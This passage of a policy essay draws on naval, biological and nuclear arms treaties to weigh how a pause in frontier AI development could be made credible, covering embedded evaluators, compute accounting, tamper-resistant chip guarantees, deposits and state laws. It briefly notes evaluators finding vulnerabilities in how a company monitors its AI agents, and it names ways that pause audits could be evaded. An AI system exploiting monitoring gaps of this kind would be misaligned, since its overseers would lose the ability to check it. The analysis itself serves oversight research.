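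Slow construction and easy detection explain much of this restraint. A battleship took about four years to build, and the British Admiralty was confident that it would hear of any new one long before the ship sailed. A country that started a year early could gain at most about a year's lead, and its rivals could respond by starting their own ships. Spies were worse at judging a ship's weight, but an Italian battleship a sixth over the treaty limit did not threaten the balance of power.

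The naval treaties failed mainly because circumstances changed. Many Japanese officers had always resented Japan's smaller share, and they gained influence after the army seized Manchuria in 1931. Coe and Vaynman also attribute the collapse to political changes in Japan and Germany. The expected end hastened preparations in the final two years, but the main limits still held for more than a decade. Meanwhile, competition moved to weapons that the treaties did not limit. If an AI agreement limited only chips, competition might similarly move to better training methods.

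### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975. Its parties promised never to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but could keep germs and toxins for peaceful purposes such as making vaccines. The treaty has no end date, and a party may withdraw on three months' notice.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A party that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The United States could accept this partly because President Nixon had already renounced biological weapons in 1969. His government thought the weapons had little military value for a country with nuclear weapons, so the United States gave up little by signing, whatever the Soviet Union did.

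The Soviet Union, one of the three countries responsible for the treaty, expanded its programme instead. In 1973–74 it created Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that developed biological weapons and eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected in 1989. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk deaths.

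The Soviet Union therefore cheated from the start, and because the treaty had no last round, the expectation of one can't explain the cheating. Distrust may have contributed, however. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later recalled that he and his colleagues had believed the Americans were cheating too. If Soviet leaders believed this in 1972, inspections of American laboratories might have persuaded some of them otherwise. But the distrust may equally have been an excuse, because the Soviet Union already had a large programme before the treaty and could violate it at little risk.

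The treaty survived Soviet cheating, even after the United States publicly voiced suspicions about Sverdlovsk in 1980. American leaders still saw no need for biological weapons, so a Soviet breach gave them no reason to build their own. An agreement can survive cheating for a long time when the other parties don't need to respond in kind, but this one did not prevent the danger it was meant to remove.

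### Treaties that outlasted their deadlines

The United States and the Soviet Union limited their long-range nuclear weapons even though the limits had fixed end dates. Their first agreement on offensive missiles, in 1972, was for five years, and both said they would keep observing it after it expired in October 1977. Coe and Vaynman attribute this agreement to spy satellites, which made it possible to count missile silos without inspectors. The INF Treaty had no end date, but either side could leave on six months' notice. It lasted from 1988 until August 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of developing a banned missile.

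START I came into force in 1994 with a 15-year term and on-site inspections. After it expired in December 2009, the United States and Russia had no treaty on long-range nuclear weapons for 14 months, but neither used the gap to build up its arsenal. Wolfsthal (2020) argues in *Why Arms Control?* that binding, verified agreements like START I may have kept the nuclear arms race from getting worse.

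New START followed in February 2011. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and allowed up to 18 inspections a year. Its original term ended on 5 February 2021. CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past* recounts that some experts wanted a short extension that depended on Russia negotiating in good faith, but the two governments extended the treaty unconditionally for five years. The treaty allowed no second extension, so from then on both governments knew when it would expire.

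The United States and Russia kept roughly to New START's limits even as the checks disappeared. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, a year after it invaded Ukraine, but said it would still observe the limits. The US State Department later concluded that Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024.

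The known ending did little harm partly because neither country had much to gain from a late breach. Each could already destroy the other, and a few dozen extra warheads would not have changed that. Both also expected their rivalry to continue after the treaty ended in 2026, so either could still have responded to a late breach.

New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving no limit on US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. In *(Just Like) New START is Over*, *Arms Control Wonk* hosts Lewis and Stein (2026) discussed a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. President Putin had offered to observe the old limits for another year if the United States did too. Washington wanted a better agreement that included China, and six months later there was no dialogue, according to *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (Kommersant, 2026).

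Each side has since had reason to watch for a build-up. In July a Russian diplomat alleged that the United States had confirmed it was ready to put stored warheads back on missiles and convert some bombers to carry nuclear weapons, though he said it was not yet talking about directly increasing its warheads (Mamrov, *Гатилов*, 2026). On 28 September the Kremlin's spokesman said arms control talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026). In November Putin, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to Russian state media, but there are no new limits in the summary of their agreement (Blinova, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*, 2026).

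New START ended without a successor mainly because the war in Ukraine had ruined relations between the United States and Russia, and China's growing arsenal had made a two-country limit less attractive to Washington. Expected defection matters more now that the treaty is gone, because each side can add warheads to its existing missiles fairly quickly and may do so because it expects the other to.

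### How AI differs from weapons

A large data centre is about as hard to hide as a battleship under construction, but the chips inside can either serve customers or train a forbidden model. Inspectors who look closely enough to tell the difference might learn a company's training methods or help someone steal its models. An equivalent of the INF sensor would measure how much training the chips had done without revealing the code or data.

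Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be less risky at civilian sites than at military bases, which favours AI arms control, since most large data centres belong to companies. This advantage will shrink if armed forces run more of their work in those data centres. Coe and Vaynman treat the cost of inspection as negligible, whereas Gan makes it the main limit on an AI pause and leaves out the risk that inspectors will expose secrets. A real agreement would have to overcome both the cost and the risk to secrets.

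A greater difficulty for AI agreements is the shorter time to respond to a violation. The naval powers had years to respond to a new battleship, and the United States could take nearly eight months to answer the Soviet atmospheric tests. In Gan's main example, the time a follower needs to catch up with a paused leader falls below eight months a little over a year into the pause. Two equally capable countries start with no gap to close. At the original monitoring cost, their agreement can hold only if a cheating country would need a lead of at least 6.89 months to gain a decisive advantage.

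AI companies might restart faster than Kennedy's nuclear laboratories could, because they would still be selling their existing models during a pause. That would keep many of the same engineers and chips at work. A company that secretly prepared to break the pause would then have less of an advantage, though an open breach could turn into a race within days.

Private ownership makes it harder to know who has cheated. Governments controlled the nuclear tests of 1961, but an AI company could break a pause without its government's knowledge, and a rival government might not believe that the company had acted alone. AI researchers, however, change employers and speak publicly far more freely than Biopreparat's scientists could, so a large secret project at an American company would probably leak sooner than the Soviet programme did. The same may not be true of a military laboratory or a company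 in a more closed country.

The greatest difference may be the value of a short lead. Kennedy told Americans in 1962 that the Soviet tests had not in themselves given the Soviet Union nuclear superiority, and the two countries were able to sign a treaty the next year. If a few months' lead in AI proved decisive, the victim of a breach would have no chance to recover and negotiate again. Coe and Vaynman note that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few hidden weapons matter less when both sides already have many. By the same reasoning, countries could more safely agree to limit AI while cheating would bring only a modest advantage than when the next model might bring a decisive one.

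## Terms that make a safety promise easier to believe

Companies and governments can choose the terms of an agreement, even though they can't choose what their rivals want. Good terms reduce the gain from cheating, give the other parties more time to respond, or remove the known last chance to defect. Most terms do only one of these things, so a credible pause would need several terms.

### Promises that depend on what others do

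A conditional promise protects a company from the loss it would suffer by holding back alone. That loss makes doubt so damaging in an assurance game. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) sets out such a scheme, which Felstead later examined for antitrust risk. When one developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, that developer pauses work on it and the others pause work on similar models. All of them also restrict access to similar models already in use and stop publishing related research. The developers might share an auditor, who would tell the others about the failure.

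Alaga and Schuett's scheme gives a developer less to lose by admitting to a failed test, because its closest rivals pause too. But a weaker rival whose models don't count as "similar" can carry on and catch up, and Alaga and Schuett leave others to define both similarity and the danger threshold. They also acknowledge that the scheme has no monitoring or enforcement by default. In a survey they cite, 93 percent of 51 experts thought AGI developers should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. This is evidence that the rule is popular, but the experts gave up nothing by endorsing it.

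Conditional promises can also leave everyone waiting. Suppose three companies each promise to pause once the other two have. All three can keep their word without ever pausing. Anthropic's June offer, to slow down if the other leading developers verifiably did so, has the same weakness. Companies can avoid it by agreeing on a trigger that doesn't require anyone to go first, such as a failed test or a date on which they all stop. Each company then has to believe that the others will stop, and needs a way to find out quickly if they don't.

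### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators could find a secret breach sooner, so a company that cheated would gain less before its rivals responded. Anthropic began to bring them in soon after Amodei's promise in September. On 18 September, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced an arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) added that a team from METR had started to receive employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do.

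METR also has more freedom to publish than before. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the company's August report under older terms. Anthropic could have vetoed that whole review, although it removed nothing. Under the new terms it has no veto, but it can still require METR to remove sensitive information in agreed categories, and it decides what belongs in them.

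In the first assessment with deeper access, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, although METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the information could "accelerate other AI developers". That is a reasonable concern, but in a pause those developers are the ones who need convincing. Governments face the same conflict between secrecy and verification in arms inspections. The conflict would be less severe for a narrow promise, because evaluators could confirm, without revealing how a company trains its models, that it had done no training above an agreed size.

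Most safety promises are not that precise. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies' current claims about the risk of losing control are too imprecise for anyone to verify. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as they can. Companies find it legally and socially difficult to share details in private, so they learn about one another mainly from public documents. Published evidence would give them common knowledge of what each is doing and let outside scientists judge whether an evaluator had been too friendly. By that standard, the November redactions were a serious loss.

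Critics also question whether the evaluators are independent. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff, close social ties to AI companies and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have such ties. Funding is another difficulty. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture for its work, although the company would prefer pooled or government funding.

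Philanthropy doesn't fully solve this problem. Transluce, a nonprofit evaluator, discloses in its *Independence and Transparency Policy* that 38 percent of its 2025 revenue came from employees of Anthropic and OpenAI. The donations were unrestricted, and Transluce refuses money that would give a donor editorial control. But an evaluator in this position could still worry about offending its donors.

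Evaluators without authority could still serve as an alarm, because rivals would notice if a company expelled its evaluators during a pause. The companies could agree beforehand to treat an expulsion as a breach. This would work only if every participant had evaluators who stayed for the whole pause. METR reports that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitors its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Such a short visit can reveal flaws in one system, but it can't show what a company does for the rest of a six-month pause.

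### Counting chips and building rules into them

Records of computing power give evaluators something definite to check. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that companies use at least 70 percent of their computing power to serve outside customers and 25 percent for safety research, which would leave at most 5 percent for making their models more capable. Companies would still earn revenue, so each month of restraint would cost them less than a month of complete halt.

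Companies would also have to publish the code and results of their safety research, with limited exceptions. An auditor then wouldn't have to decide whether each experiment was really about safety, because a company that used the share of resources it had set aside for safety to improve its models would pay the whole cost and share the benefits with its competitors.

The auditors would have to measure accurately, because a company could double the computing power for capability research by secretly cutting the customers' share from 70 to 65 percent. A company could also disguise research as customer service by having another firm use its model to generate training data and then buying the data. The AI Futures Project would therefore ban companies from buying AI-generated data or training on customers' data. It thinks interviews with whistleblowers might be enough to verify the limits if penalties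 were harsh, but would prefer auditors with extensive access.

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees would build some of the checks into the chips. In *Part III* of a series on the idea, Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe a processor that would sit beside the AI chip in a tamper-resistant case and could prove what the chip had done or stop it from breaking agreed rules. The device would also reduce doubts about successors, since a new president or chief executive couldn't remove a rule simply by giving an order. Aarne and Petrie argue that an agreement based on these chips could be stable under reasonable assumptions, because the first party to defect would gain little.

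Countries that distrust each other would need to trust the same device. One solution is to put two processors on each chip, one from each bloc, and have the chip shut down if their outputs differ. Alternatively, each bloc could build the protective case for the other's chips, so each would have a reason to make the case hard to open.

Inspectors would also take finished devices at random and examine them closely. If they test one device in a thousand, their chance of finding at least one of n compromised devices is 1 − 0.999ⁿ:

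| Compromised devices | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99% |

This protects well against a large secret training run, which may need thousands of chips, but poorly against the theft of a powerful model, for which one compromised device may be enough. Countries would also have to register and manage the AI chips that lack the device, or a cheater could stockpile them. Aarne and Petrie think a basic system could grow fairly quickly but high assurance would take longer, so these devices would probably do little for a pause that began next year.

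### Notice, renewal and the cost of leaving

If a promise has no fixed end date, companies have no obvious last round from which to begin backward induction. Alaga and Schuett's pause, for example, ends when developers meet safety thresholds, though companies may still foresee when that will happen or disagree about whether it has.

Regular reviews are an alternative, but much depends on what happens if the parties can't agree. If a pause lapses unless everyone renews it, one reluctant company can end it by doing nothing. If it continues until somebody gives notice, that company has to act publicly, and the others have time to prepare. The Washington naval treaty continued by default, so Japan had to give two years' notice to end it, whereas New START expired. Aarne and Petrie combine the two approaches in their proposal for chips, in which updates to the rules would have limited lifetimes,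 with baseline rules as a fallback.

Short, renewable commitments limit what each company risks by trusting the others. For example, companies could pause for a month, let inspectors report, and then decide whether to continue. But a company that expects the next renewal to fail will spend the current month preparing to race, so short commitments can also make companies doubt each other more.

Companies can also make it expensive to abandon a commitment, by signing contracts that make them liable for a breach or by placing deposits with a neutral party. A deposit discourages companies that already plan to cheat from signing, because they expect to lose it. Internal rules can slow future leaders from reversing a commitment, but only if somebody else has to consent. Anthropic's board has to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust before it changes the RSP, but doesn't need the trust's approval.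 Reputation is a less reliable deterrent, since investors bought Anthropic's shares in record amounts nine months after it withdrew its promise to pause.

All these terms need somebody to decide whether a breach has occurred. A company might refuse to pay a large deposit if its rivals could accuse it falsely, and a court might strike down the contract as a restraint of trade.

### A six-month pause with different terms

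An example with invented numbers shows how the terms work together. Two equally capable companies agree to pause training for six months. Each month of joint restraint is worth 6 to each company, because it makes a disaster less likely, and each month of lead over the other is worth 10. A company that has stopped needs one month to prepare before training again. Once either company resumes, the rest of the pause is worth nothing to either.

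Suppose first that the pause is a pledge with no inspections. A company that secretly resumes with five months left gains a five-month lead worth 50 but loses 30 in benefits from the pause, so it ends up 20 better off.

With monitoring, inspectors have an 80 percent chance of discovering secret training after one month. The other company then needs a month to restart, which leaves the cheating company two months ahead. The cheating company's lead is therefore worth 26 on average (0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 50). That is less than the 30 it gives up, so cheating is no longer worthwhile with five months left.

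The companies then agree that neither may prepare to train without giving 30 days' notice. A company that openly leaves the agreement no longer gains a lead, because its rival can be ready on the same day. Secret preparation is now itself a breach, so inspectors can catch a cheating company a month earlier and reduce its lead to one month.

| Terms | Gain from cheating with five months left | Three months left | One month left |
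|---|---|---|---|
| Bare pledge | +20 | +12 | +4 |
| Monitoring | −4 | +4 | +4 |
| Monitoring and 30-day notice | −12 | −4 | +4 |
| Monitoring, notice and a deposit of 5 | −16 | −8 | 0 |

Even with monitoring and notice, a company that cheats in the final month gains 4, because it gets a one-month lead whether or not inspectors catch it. That small gain could be enough to destroy the agreement by backward induction. A deposit of 5 removes the gain, because a company that cheats has an 80 percent chance of losing the deposit, an expected loss of 4. Backward induction then can't start from the final month.

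The necessary deposit rises quickly with the value of a lead. If each month of lead were worth 20 instead of 10, the gain in the last month would be 14, and the deposit would have to be 17.5. If a one-month lead could be decisive, the companies might not be able to afford a large enough deposit. The 80 percent chance of detection is also a generous assumption for companies that have just begun to admit evaluators, and better monitoring costs more.

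### When a promise becomes a legal duty

Laws can impose penalties that companies would struggle to impose on each other. California, New York and the European Union have turned parts of the voluntary safety frameworks into duties for the largest developers:

| Law | When it applies | Main duties | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents | $1 million per violation |
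| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Register with the state, publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act, rules for the most capable general-purpose models | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026, under the Act as adopted in 2024 | Assess and reduce serious risks, protect models from theft and report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

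Illinois has passed a similar law that takes effect in 2027, as Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as measures on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. They do not limit how quickly a company may develop its models.

The state fines are small compared with the value of a lead in AI. New York counts a developer as large if its annual revenue is above $500 million, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Even the smallest such company earns more than $1 million a day, so it could pay the maximum first fine with less than a day's revenue. The maximum EU fine of 3 percent is about 11 days' revenue. Any of these fines might persuade a company to file a report on time, but none is likely to stop it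 from racing for a decisive lead.

SB 53 also does more to stop companies from breaking their frameworks than from rewriting them. A developer has to follow its published framework, but it may change it if it publishes the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause less than two months after the law took effect. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that industry lobbying weakened the law before it passed.

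The laws may reassure governments more than they reassure competitors. As Bot Mutiny notes, New York's incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so companies can't use them to check on rivals and have to trust the state to investigate and act. Both states have taken steps to do so. On 17 November, New York's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). On 29 September, California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI as part of an investigation that includes the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) adds that the state is monitoring the whole industry's compliance with its laws.

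California legislators proposed much stronger rules on 7 December. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *RTFB* that one bill, SB 27, would limit the share of computing power that companies use for AI research, set minimum spending on safety and security, and delay the use of new models for AI research. It could also limit the speed of progress directly. The delay resembles an AI Futures Project proposal that companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research. A company that secretly trained a better model would have to break another rule to use it to build the next one, which would give auditors another chance to catch the company. But if the bill became law, the companies it covered would still have to worry about developers whom California can't regulate.

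### Government pressure without a law

The US government has also put pressure on developers without passing a law. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before their release. The order expressly creates no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI later limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) cites these events in describing the framework as a licensing system in practice.

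The government can therefore quickly impose a much larger cost than a $1 million fine. That gives companies a strong reason to cooperate with officials, whatever they expect their rivals to do. However, giving officials access to models before release would not secure a pause, because a company could submit every finished model for testing while training the next one at full speed.

Informal pressure is also a poor way to reassure competitors. In early November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that officials would not disclose how the framework worked. A company can't tell from a secret arrangement whether its rivals face the same demands or whether officials would punish them for the same conduct. The next administration could also use its discretion differently, so a company that accepts a delay this year has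 little assurance that its rivals will have to accept one later.
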